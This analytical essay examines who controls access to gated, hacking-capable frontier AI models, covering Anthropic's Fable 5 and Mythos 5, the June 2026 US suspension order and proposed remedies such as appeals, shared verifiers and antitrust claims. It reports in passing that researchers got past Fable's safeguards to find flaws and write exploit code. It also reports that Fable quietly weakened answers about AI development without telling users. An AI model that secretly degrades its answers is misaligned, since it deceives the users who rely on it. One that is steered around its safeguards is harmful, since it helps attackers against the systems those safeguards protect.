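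In the next quarter, CrowdStrike added a record $333 million in net new annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of subscriptions gained minus those lost), with a record contribution from new customers. Management attributed the growth to the "Mythos moment", which it said had persuaded the mass market that adopting AI requires security. But fear of AI-assisted attacks would raise demand for every security vendor, admitted or not. In the quarter after that, CrowdStrike added $419.2 million, 58% more than a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributed this growth to customers moving more of their security onto CrowdStrike's platform under a flexible licensing plan.

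One company's success can't settle the question, particularly when that company was already large and growing. A better test would compare the contracts won by security firms that joined in April with those won by similar firms that joined in June or October. If access attracts customers, the early group should win more contracts while the others lacked access, and its lead should stop growing after they join. Researchers would need sales figures from the companies and a full list of members with admission dates, but Anthropic didn't name most of the organisations it admitted in April and June.

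## Is the gate used for commercial or political ends?

Excluded firms have a much more serious complaint if the developer kept them out for its own benefit. A company that can refuse service on safety grounds could use the same power to hold back its competitors, and a government that can give the company orders could use it too.

### Fable 5 and the people building rival models

Anthropic gave critics their strongest example on June 9, 2026, when it released Fable 5. The model's filters for hacking and biology notify users when they are triggered. Another safeguard limited help with frontier AI development without notifying users. If someone asked for help with the infrastructure for training a large model, for instance, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage listing possible methods,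 which included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity.

Anthropic did disclose the practice, in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. Anthropic expected the practice to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). But that is an average, and people who build models for a living might run into the safeguard every day. They also couldn't tell whether a poor answer came from a hard problem or from Anthropic's interference.

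Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. The next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not remove them. Blocked requests in its apps now go to a weaker Opus model, with a notice to the user. Software developers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

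Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, accepted the limits on hacking and bioweapons but called this one a "raw demonstration of power". In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (Ng, 2026), he asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding people to research rival search engines. He also points out that Anthropic benefited from openly published research. The Microsoft comparison works only if a new AI model is about as harmless as a new spreadsheet program, which Anthropic disputes.

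In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gives a safety reason for the filter. It fears speeding up AI development in general, and in particular helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argues that the filter stops the developers most willing to break that rule.

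### Windsurf and Cursor

Anthropic and OpenAI have also moved to cut off companies after learning that a competitor was buying them. Windsurf and Cursor make programming tools that let users choose among several developers' models. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic ended Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Anthropic said that its computing capacity was limited and that it was favouring lasting partnerships, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Cuts Windsurf’s Claude Access Following OpenAI Acquisition Reports*. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had been willing to pay for the full capacity.

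OpenAI did something similar after SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's maker. On August 28, 2026, it announced that it would end Cursor's contract and proposed November 12 as the final day, giving 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Elon Musk's businesses had broken their contracts before. Euronext reported that within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

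Both companies let users get around the cut-off by connecting their own accounts to the tool. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) nevertheless describes access to models as a "competitive instrument" and argues that the decision strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own programming product.

Both cases concerned ordinary commercial access, so they aren't evidence that either company misused a safety gate. They do show that a company can lose access because of who acquires it, even if its own conduct hasn't changed. OpenAI also mentioned its next model, Astra, and said that more capable AI gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its technology. That may be true, but a more dangerous model also gives a developer a more plausible reason to refuse a competitor's subsidiary.

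### A safety reason or a pretext?

Fable's limits on AI development are harder to classify, because they were part of the model's safety filters and also hindered Anthropic's competitors. Those who think safety was the motive can point out that Anthropic chose a narrow set of engineering tasks and says the filter shouldn't affect most AI research. Sceptics can point out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. Both may be partly right, since a company can sincerely believe its rivals are dangerous and also be glad to slow them down.

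Outsiders can't observe Anthropic's motives, but they can compare what it did with what a safety reason would lead them to expect:

| What to check | Expected if safety is the reason | What Anthropic did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | It describes the danger before imposing the restriction | Described it in February, four months before Fable |
| Exceptions | A competitor with strong safeguards can qualify | Filtered requests by subject, and banned competing models in its terms |
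| Openness | It is as open about this filter as about filters for graver dangers | Hid this one and disclosed the others to users |
| Its own conduct | It restrains the same work inside the company | Used its newest model extensively in its own work |

Anthropic's early warning is good evidence that it didn't invent the worry to justify the filter. But the lack of an exception suggests that this worry may not be the main reason for the filter. Anthropic lifts its hacking and biology filters for people who pass its checks, and if it mainly feared developers with poor safeguards, it could similarly let a laboratory show that it has good ones. Its terms instead rule out competing models however careful the competitor is.

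Secrecy might improve safety, because people who don't know a filter has caught them are less likely to look for a way around it. But this reason applies at least as well to someone designing a virus, and Anthropic notifies that person. Anthropic also gave up the secrecy within two days of the release, which suggests it wasn't essential.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried. He argued that the technology keeps advancing and the imbalance of power grows. Anthropic could answer that it trusts its own safeguards more than other companies', but every developer could say the same. Still, the danger appears to have been modest in June. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was far from replacing its researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's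 pace of progress.

The filter can hardly slow down OpenAI and Google, which have strong models of their own. It matters more to developers without a model comparable to Fable. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* infers that Anthropic was worried about rivals "especially in China", and adds that critics feared for academic research. The safety reason fits hindering a Chinese laboratory with weak safeguards, but not a university group that studies how models learn.

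Anthropic's safety concern was probably real, but its commercial interest may well have made the restriction broader than that concern required. If Anthropic exempted outside researchers and competitors who pass an independent safety check, that would be strong evidence that the restriction is meant for safety. Safety would look more like a pretext if Anthropic exempted its business partners but refused equally careful rivals, or if it kept the filter after equally good models were free to download.

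### The order of June 12

Three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic lost control over who could use them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order calling for a voluntary framework for government access to new models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them worldwide |
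| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Anthropic's models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The US government's directive used export controls, the rules that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. It applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of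 the national security concern.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. The researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so the government and Amazon could check it.

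Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers face continuing disruption because of a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new.

As conditions of the restoration, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on model releases, and disclose malicious use. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic falls short or circumstances change. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

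Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, and the administration was trying in court to label the company a supply-chain risk. The directive also does badly on the kind of checks that apply to Fable's filter, because the government had published no threshold for recalling a model and left GPT-5.5 on sale although, by Anthropic's account, that model could find the same flaws.

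The best evidence against pure retaliation is that OpenAI faced restrictions two weeks later. However, OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own. The Center for American Progress is highly critical of the administration, but its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

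Ng thinks Anthropic is partly to blame for the order. He argues that when a company markets its product as frightening, the government becomes more likely to agree and to control it. But a company with a truly dangerous model has to warn people somehow, and the UK's AI Security Institute had independently confirmed Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

### Approval customer by customer

The government became more involved in the details of admission with GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

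Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would decide on customers one by one until the wider release, according to The Decoder. Quartz (2026) reported that the first group had 20 partners. OpenAI complied, but wrote in its announcement that such a process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including developers and businesses, and so shouldn't become "the long-term default". The restriction lasted about 12 days.

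The June 2 executive order had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the government created it anyway, because a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just forced a competitor's models offline. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime in practice, and Lawfare described it as de facto licensing in October.

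The comparison with licensing is, if anything, too generous, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully create a permit system without authority from an existing or new statute, which would normally provide such protections. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

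The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical ways a president could abuse secret rules. The administration could classify the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and give it a new model before an election, while the Democrats waited. It could also delay one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The center presents no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect such abuses because they don't know the criteria.

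The government also has a standing role in Anthropic's program because it helps review applicants for Specialized Access. It has a legitimate interest in who practises attacking power grids, and it may know about threats that Anthropic can't see. But a rejected company may never learn whether Anthropic or the government turned it down.

### The rule that favoured American organisations

On June 26 the government let Mythos 5 return, but only for a set of US organisations. Glasswing's foreign members had to wait, even though Anthropic had chosen them by the same criterion as the American ones. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still working with the government to restore access for the wider group, and announced the next day that both models were back.

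The Commerce Department ended the legal restriction on foreign nationals when it lifted the export controls. By September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals and organisations through its verification programs. Anthropic's own rules still excluded firms controlled from China or Russia.

An order based on nationality is awkward for any international business. An American bank, for example, may have hundreds of foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A bank with such controls could have told Anthropic which employees were American, but in June Anthropic also had to deal with millions of individual users.

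### What the government gained from the gate

In June, the government overruled Anthropic in an afternoon, although critics of gated access had worried that a private company would decide by itself who could defend important systems. Emerson's account of power explains how the government's power extended to Anthropic's customers. They depended on Anthropic for the model, and Anthropic depended on the government for permission to provide it, so the government could disrupt the work of companies it had never dealt with.

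The government could stop both Fable and Mythos because Anthropic ran them on computers it controlled, not because Anthropic vetted customers. Fable was on general sale, and it became unavailable along with Mythos. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, the order could have stopped further distribution but couldn't have deleted copies people had already downloaded.

Vetting let the government be selective. Anthropic had a list of approved Mythos customers, which made it practical to readmit some American organisations five days before the general public got Fable back. This was useful because those organisations protect systems that many people rely on. But a government could also use this kind of list to reward its friends.

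The episode also changes the value of having a second supplier. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance each year of losing access because of any one developer's decision, and that developers decide independently. Suppose also a 1% chance that the US government suspends all American models of this kind.

- chance of losing access with one developer = 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 3.0%
- chance of losing access to both of two developers = 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.02²) ≈ 1.0%

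With these invented figures, adding a second American developer removes two thirds of the risk. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the government, so a third American developer would hardly help. In June the bank would have done better than in this example, because the government didn't suspend all American models at once. Someone who lost Fable could still use GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model.

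Open-weight models are largely beyond the government's reach. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration left them out of its framework, which relies on cooperation from developers. The testing firm that both Anthropic and OpenAI reject therefore has an advantage over admitted customers, because the Commerce Department can't switch off its downloaded model, though that model may be half a year behind.

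### Foreign governments look for alternatives

Ng reports that the June order led to discussions in "many capitals around the world" about AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without another government's permission. He names no government or new policy, so this is weak evidence of what foreign governments did.

His explanation of why they would react is more convincing. He argues that China made slow progress on its own computer chips for decades, until American restrictions gave it an urgent reason to speed up. The United States looked harder for other sources of rare-earth minerals after China threatened its supply. A country whose hospitals and banks have just lost access to an American model has a similar reason to pay for an alternative, even if Washington restores access within three weeks.

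Finding an alternative is difficult. Ng acknowledges that training a frontier model isn't easy, and he expects more investment in open-source models. The best open-source models come largely from China, so a European government that adopted them to depend less on Washington might then depend on Chinese companies for new versions, though it could keep the version it had. A foreign bank that relies on Mythos can't be sure of keeping access, because the letter that ended the June controls also lets the Commerce Department reimpose them.

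## Ways to keep the gate while limiting the gatekeeper's power

Most proposals for reform accept that somebody has to check who gets a hacking tool, and try to limit what the checker can do with that position. Each works on a different source of power and costs something in safety or speed:

| Remedy | Power it weakens | Main cost | What exists now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published criteria, reasons and appeals | The developer's discretion | Impostors learn what to forge | Criteria, but no promised reasons or appeals |
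| An outside check that several developers accept | Lock-in | One mistake opens several models | Anthropic accepts some outside accreditations as evidence |
| Expiry dates on exclusive access | Members' head start | The date may come before the repairs | No dates fixed in advance |
| Results without the model | Members' advantage over outsiders | Less flexible work | Claude Security and managed services |
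| Admission by an independent or public body | The developer's choice of customers | Delay, capture and more power for the state | The US government helps review Anthropic's top tier |

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access. Its complaint is about accountability: who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people denied access can do about it.

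Anthropic sets its criteria fairly well, because its rules list the credentials it accepts from each kind of applicant. OpenAI describes broad factors, including an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a famous company can show much more easily than a small one. Neither company promises refused applicants more than a chance to reapply.

An appeal would help most if someone outside the admissions team decided it and had to give reasons. Impostors can use those reasons to learn what to forge, so a developer could tell the applicant which credential fell short but show evidence of suspected fraud only to the reviewer.

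Reviewers will make mistakes too. Suppose again that a developer wrongly rejects 20% of honest firms and wrongly admits 5% of attackers. Every rejected applicant appeals, and the reviewers admit half of the honest firms and 2% of the attackers:

- honest firms still rejected = 20% × 0.5 = 10%
- attackers admitted = 5% + 95% × 0.02 ≈ 7%

That is easier to accept for malware analysis than for practice attacks on power grids, so a developer might reasonably offer fuller appeals in its lower tiers.

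Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, want public rules for early access modelled on coordinated disclosure. The rules would set out who is eligible, what members must do in return, in what order organisations get access, who coordinates the process and who enforces it. Without such rules, they argue, an excluded company can only guess whether it was left out because of risk, relevance or relationships. They think this needs no licensing regime. But if the rules are voluntary, a developer can drop them when they become inconvenient. Comcast would also probably do well under criteria that favour critical infrastructure.

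Developers face a similar problem with the US government. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), senators asked the administration which agencies would classify models as security risks, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. A firm that Anthropic has refused access could ask Anthropic much the same questions.

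### One check for several developers

Switching developers is hard partly because each one vets customers from scratch, and their decisions can differ. In a forum thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported that Anthropic's program had approved them instantly, while OpenAI's refused them even though they had passed its outside identity check. The user suspected a bug, and support staff couldn't say what was wrong. This is one person's account, but a shared check would remove this kind of obstacle.

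Anthropic already accepts some outside accreditations as evidence, including CREST and the British government's CHECK scheme for penetration testers, but it still makes the decision itself.

Developers could go further by honouring each other's approvals, or by all relying on a single verifier. With the same invented error rates, two developers and independent mistakes, the choice matters a good deal:

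| Arrangement | Honest firm gets both models | Gets only one | Gets neither | Attacker gets at least one | Attacker gets both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each developer decides for itself | 64% | 32% | 4% | 10% | 0.25% |
| Either approval counts for both | 96% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| One shared verifier | 80% | 0% | 20% | 5% | 5% |

Lock-in falls most if the two developers honour each other's approvals, because nearly every honest firm could then move freely between them. This lets in no more attackers, but each attacker who is approved gets access to both models. A single verifier keeps out more attackers, but it also rejects a fifth of honest firms, which then have nowhere else to apply, so it would need a good appeals process.

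If developers accept each other's approvals, they also have to accept each other's expulsions, including mistaken ones. They could instead share the evidence behind an expulsion and each decide for themselves, which would be slower but would keep the others from automatically repeating one company's mistake.

### Shortening the head start

BSA (2026), a software industry group, wants a "structured and predictable process" that gives trusted defenders access before a model's general release. Outsiders would also benefit from knowing when to expect access. If Anthropic had limited Project Glasswing's exclusivity to 90 days, the limit Project Zero normally sets on keeping a flaw secret, applications would have opened around July 6, three months earlier than they did.

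A fixed date may come before the flaws are patched, and most of those Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November. A sensible compromise would be a default date that the developer could postpone only by persuading an outside reviewer that the remaining flaws justified the delay. In biology there is no repair to wait for, so a date could end one group's exclusive access but couldn't safely end the vetting.

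Expiry dates don't make customers less dependent on the developer. On July 7, a newly eligible firm would still have had to apply to Anthropic.

Giving people results without the model has a similar limit. It lets a software company find flaws in its software without anyone having to decide whether to trust the company with exploits. OpenAI forbids the use of Daybreak in customer-facing products but directs companies that want to build them to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. Approving many competing sellers would keep any one of them from taking advantage of a hospital that buys such a product, but it would not reduce the developer's power. A penetration-testing firm gains little from these arrangements, because it sells finished results itself.

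### Letting somebody else decide

In April, Anthropic suggested an independent body that would bring together companies and public organisations to continue projects like Glasswing. Anthropic did not say that this body would choose who gets the model, so giving it that role would go beyond the proposal.

Several American plans for outside review would cover AI models but not the customers who get access to them. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a Google proposal under which developers would submit models to a new body up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deployment in the United States. It is not yet settled how the body would be funded or whether it would have guaranteed access to the models. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes mandatory review by independent organisations or by the government's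 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it describes as understaffed.

Reviewing customers would be a much larger job. Suppose 200,000 of the organisations and people that Anthropic thinks need such tools were to apply. At two hours per application, about 220 people would have to work full time for a year to review them all. Government involvement may also cause delays. In Anthropic's own program, the only tier without a target time is the one that the US government helps review, but that tier also has the riskiest applications, so the government isn't necessarily the cause.

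The body would therefore work better if it set standards, accredited private verifiers and heard appeals, and left ordinary applications to the verifiers. Powerful people could still capture it. Developers might fund it, large members might dominate its committees, and a government might pressure its staff. In 2012, one company on the Xen Project's early-warning list delayed publication of a vulnerability by pressuring other people's employers.

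A public gate also gives the state a say over which businesses can defend themselves, and in June the US government used its power over Anthropic without publishing any criteria. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. RUSI also argues that a shared standard would help developers resist political pressure, because a government now deals with each company separately. This is plausible if the government has accepted the standard, but a government willing to override its own rules could override the standard too.

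Nationality makes the design harder. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency got to test Mythos 5 only after Brussels negotiated for access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). An American verifier might be independent of Anthropic and still put foreign firms last. Accrediting verifiers in several countries would reduce that risk, but the program would have to trust even the weakest of them.

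### The essential facilities doctrine

A refused company could instead ask an American court to order the developer to serve it. It might rely on the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist that controls something its competitors need may have to share it on non-discriminatory terms. The usual test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), a federal appeals court decision. The company has to show four things:

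1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI sold long-distance telephone service over microwave towers, but its calls could reach customers' telephones only through local lines that AT&T controlled. Building a second local network would have required millions of miles of cable. AT&T refused MCI some connections without a legitimate business or technical reason, and the court upheld the jury's finding that this was unlawful.

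The first requirement, monopoly power, would be hard to prove against the developer of a gated model. John Taladay, a critic of the doctrine, writes in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023) that proof of monopoly power typically requires a market share above 70%, and that American courts almost never find it below 50%. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to AI models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. A firm refused access would argue for a narrower market, such as models that can write advanced exploits. Anthropic may have dominated that market last spring, but OpenAI is now a serious competitor.

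The model must also be essential, not just very useful. Taladay quotes a court that treated a facility as essential only if controlling it gives the power to eliminate competition in the market that depends on it. Testing firms without Mythos may work more slowly, but there is no good evidence that they are losing their customers, let alone going out of business.

No small testing firm could duplicate a frontier model, which helps such a firm meet the second requirement. But OpenAI has built one, and several other developers probably would have too by the time a court ruled. MCI asked for an injunction in 1973 and got the appeals court's decision ten years later. It won a preliminary injunction quickly, but AT&T dismantled the connections as soon as a higher court set it aside. Ramzanali and Rajan warn of a "serial monopoly", in which developers take turns holding a temporary lead. Antitrust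 litigation is poorly suited to that problem because a developer may lose its lead before the case is decided.

To show denial, a refused company must compete with the developer. A company that sells code-scanning software competes with Anthropic, which sells Claude Security, but a bank doesn't. Anthropic could argue that it hasn't denied access, because the company can use the general-release version, take a lower tier or apply again after seven days.

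Safety bears on feasibility. Adding one more customer is technically trivial, but the MCI court recognised that an owner can have good reasons to refuse. It cited an earlier case in which a produce market's owners could turn away a tenant because of limited space or the tenant's unsound finances. A real danger that an applicant would misuse a hacking tool, or let someone steal its access, should be at least as good a reason.

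That defence works against a demand to serve everyone, but it is weaker against a firm with the same credentials and security controls as a competitor Anthropic has already admitted. Anthropic would then have to explain why this applicant is more dangerous, and a judge would have to assess the explanation. If the judge accepted it, sharing with that firm would count as infeasible in law on safety grounds, even though the technical work would take minutes.

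### What Trinko changed

The U.S. Supreme Court (2004) made all such claims harder in Verizon v. Trinko. A New York law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T complained that Verizon, which controlled the local network, filled rivals' orders late to drive their customers away. A 1996 statute already required Verizon to share its network, and regulators had penalised it for these failures.

The Court ruled against the law firm. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage the monopolist and its rivals from investing, that negotiations between competitors can lead to collusion, and that judges make poor "central planners" of prices and terms. The Court said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to recognise or reject it in this case. It added that the doctrine has no purpose where access already exists.

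Setting terms for a gated model would be even harder than setting a telephone price, because the court would also have to decide how much monitoring was enough. But a refused competitor still has one useful argument under Trinko. Verizon created the services its rivals wanted only because the statute required it to, and the Court distinguished this from cases in which a company refused to sell a rival something it already sold to others. Anthropic already sells Mythos to many approved customers, so a refusal looks more like those cases.

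An expelled competitor would have a better claim than one that Anthropic never admitted. In the Aspen Skiing case, the owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that competitor tickets even at the retail price. Giving up profitable sales suggested that the company wanted to hurt its competitor. A developer that cut off a paying rival without any sign of misuse would raise the same suspicion, though the Court placed Aspen Skiing at or near the outer limit of liability.

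The law professor Thomas Nachbar, writing in the same issue as Taladay, thinks courts should treat shared access as a remedy for anticompetitive conduct, not as a separate basis for liability. Under that approach, courts would focus on why the developer refused access, which is a better question than whether Mythos resembles a telephone network.

### Asking the Justice Department first

As an earlier and cheaper step, Singh proposes that companies ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of whether a planned collaboration is lawful. Singh would have the department examine how long exclusive access lasts, what members tell each other and whether the security reasons justify the restriction. A letter doesn't rule out later enforcement but makes it much less likely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department issued several letters faster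 than usual, saying it would not challenge medical suppliers that worked together to distribute protective equipment and medicine.

Singh suggests requiring members to use the model only to make systems more resilient, and not to improve their commercial products. This condition would be hard to apply because Google, for example, would do both by fixing security flaws in its browser.

Now that Anthropic takes applications, the letter would be more useful for the remedies than for Glasswing. Developers that agree on shared admission rules risk jointly refusing to serve outsiders and letting private practices become barriers to entry, the same problems Singh saw in Glasswing. A shared list of expelled customers would be especially risky. The developers could reduce the risk by having an outside verifier run the list, keeping prices and product plans out of their discussions, and deciding separately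 whom to serve. They could then ask the department to review the arrangement before refusing anyone under it.

Courts also have a simpler remedy when companies jointly exclude an outsider than when one company refuses to deal. In a footnote to Trinko, the Supreme Court explained that a court can order a group to admit an outsider on the same terms as its members, without working out a market price. A shared gate might therefore be easier to challenge than one Anthropic runs alone.

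The letter itself can't make a developer admit anybody, and the developer has to ask for it.

### Neutrality at a gate that discriminates

A neutrality rule would require developers to treat similar customers alike. Ramzanali and Rajan propose one covering access, speed, price and quality, with exceptions for unlawful activity, the AI efforts of adversarial nations, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. They note that English courts have applied a similar duty to inns since at least the fourteenth century. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Ramzanali and Wheeler argue for a ban on "unjust discrimination" and say developers shouldn't cut off customers for competing with them or use customers' data to copy those customers' products.

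Neither proposal is about safety gates, but a gate can comply with such a rule. The gate is meant to sort customers by risk, and the rule forbids treating customers differently when they are alike in the relevant ways. Anthropic could refuse a firm that can't secure its logins, or offer higher tiers only to professional testers, but it could not admit one testing firm and refuse an equally safe one because it sells a rival to Claude Security.

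It is hard to prove that two firms are equally safe when the developer holds the evidence and can describe a commercial refusal as a security decision. A neutrality rule would therefore need published criteria and written reasons to work. An auditor could also help by comparing refusals and waiting times for applicants that compete with the developer with those for similar applicants that don't. But the rule might lead a developer worried about lawsuits to admit doubtful applicants, or to turn away every small firm so that nobody could complain of unequal treatment.

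The rule might have more effect on Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic could still refuse a Chinese laboratory under the exception for adversarial nations, but it would need a real security reason to refuse a careful American one.

Ramzanali and Rajan see four ways to introduce neutrality: an act of Congress, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a remedy in antitrust lawsuits, or voluntary agreement. They prefer an act of Congress because an FTC rule would certainly end up in court, lawsuits would deal with one developer at a time, and companies have little reason to restrain themselves. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already prohibits discriminatory access to the largest platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI.

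### The case for open release

All of these remedies leave somebody in charge of the gate. Anyone who expects gatekeepers to misuse their position can argue that the only real remedy is to publish the model's weights. A firm with its own copy needs nobody's approval and can keep its clients' secrets on its own computers. Ramzanali and Rajan observe that developers of open-weight models should, in theory, have no technical way to discriminate among customers, though some still impose licence terms.

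The main objection to publishing a model is that people could misuse it. RUSI cites Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. A developer can monitor its own servers for such attacks but not downloaded copies, and it can't undo a mistaken publication. Attackers would also have many unpatched flaws to exploit.

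Open release greatly reduces dependence on a developer, but it is a poor remedy when a tool's main danger is that anyone can use it. A developer could promise to publish each gated model only once freely available rivals had matched it. Publication would then add little danger, but it would also do little for firms that had been refused access, since they could already download something as good. The developer would also still control its next model.

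### A refused firm in Nairobi

A hypothetical 12-person penetration-testing firm in Nairobi works for East African banks. It has been in business for four years, has three certified testers and can show a redacted report from last month. It applies for Red Team Access with everything on Anthropic's list for smaller firms. Anthropic gives it Defense Access and refuses the rest.

Under the current rules, the firm can reapply after a week, but it may not know what to change. OpenAI is the obvious alternative, but it doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. The firm can also use an open-weight model that is several months behind.

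Which remedy would help depends on why Anthropic refused:

| Remedy | Anthropic couldn't confirm the Kenyan registration | It fears that local law could force the firm to share access | The firm sells a scanner that competes with Claude Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons and appeal | Probably solves it | Lets the firm answer, perhaps without success | Helps if the reviewer is independent |
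| Shared verifier | Solves it if the verifier can check Kenyan records | Little help | Removes doubts about credentials as an excuse |
| Independent admissions body | Probably solves it | Depends on the body's view of Kenyan law | Removes Anthropic's conflict of interest |
| Essential facilities claim | Very unlikely to succeed | Very unlikely to succeed | Conceivable, but slow and expensive |
| Neutrality rule | Little help | Little help | Solves it if the firm can prove the motive |
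| Open release | Gives it the model | Gives it the model | Gives it the model |

An expiry date wouldn't help, because Anthropic has already opened the program to applications. A business review letter would matter only if Anthropic had refused the firm under rules agreed with other developers. Access to results might even hurt the firm, because its banks could buy finished tests from a competitor that Anthropic had admitted.

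The simplest remedy, a written reason, is enough for the registration problem. The firm could send a certified extract from the Kenyan register and might have access within weeks. If local law is the obstacle, the firm can't fix it by improving its own conduct, and Anthropic may be right to refuse. Anthropic could still let the firm test its clients' systems through a service run by Anthropic or an approved partner, so the firm would have no access to hand over.

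Even a successful appeal would not have protected the firm from the June directive, which barred foreign nationals whatever Anthropic thought of them. The firm would have needed a model running on its own computers to finish that week's tests.
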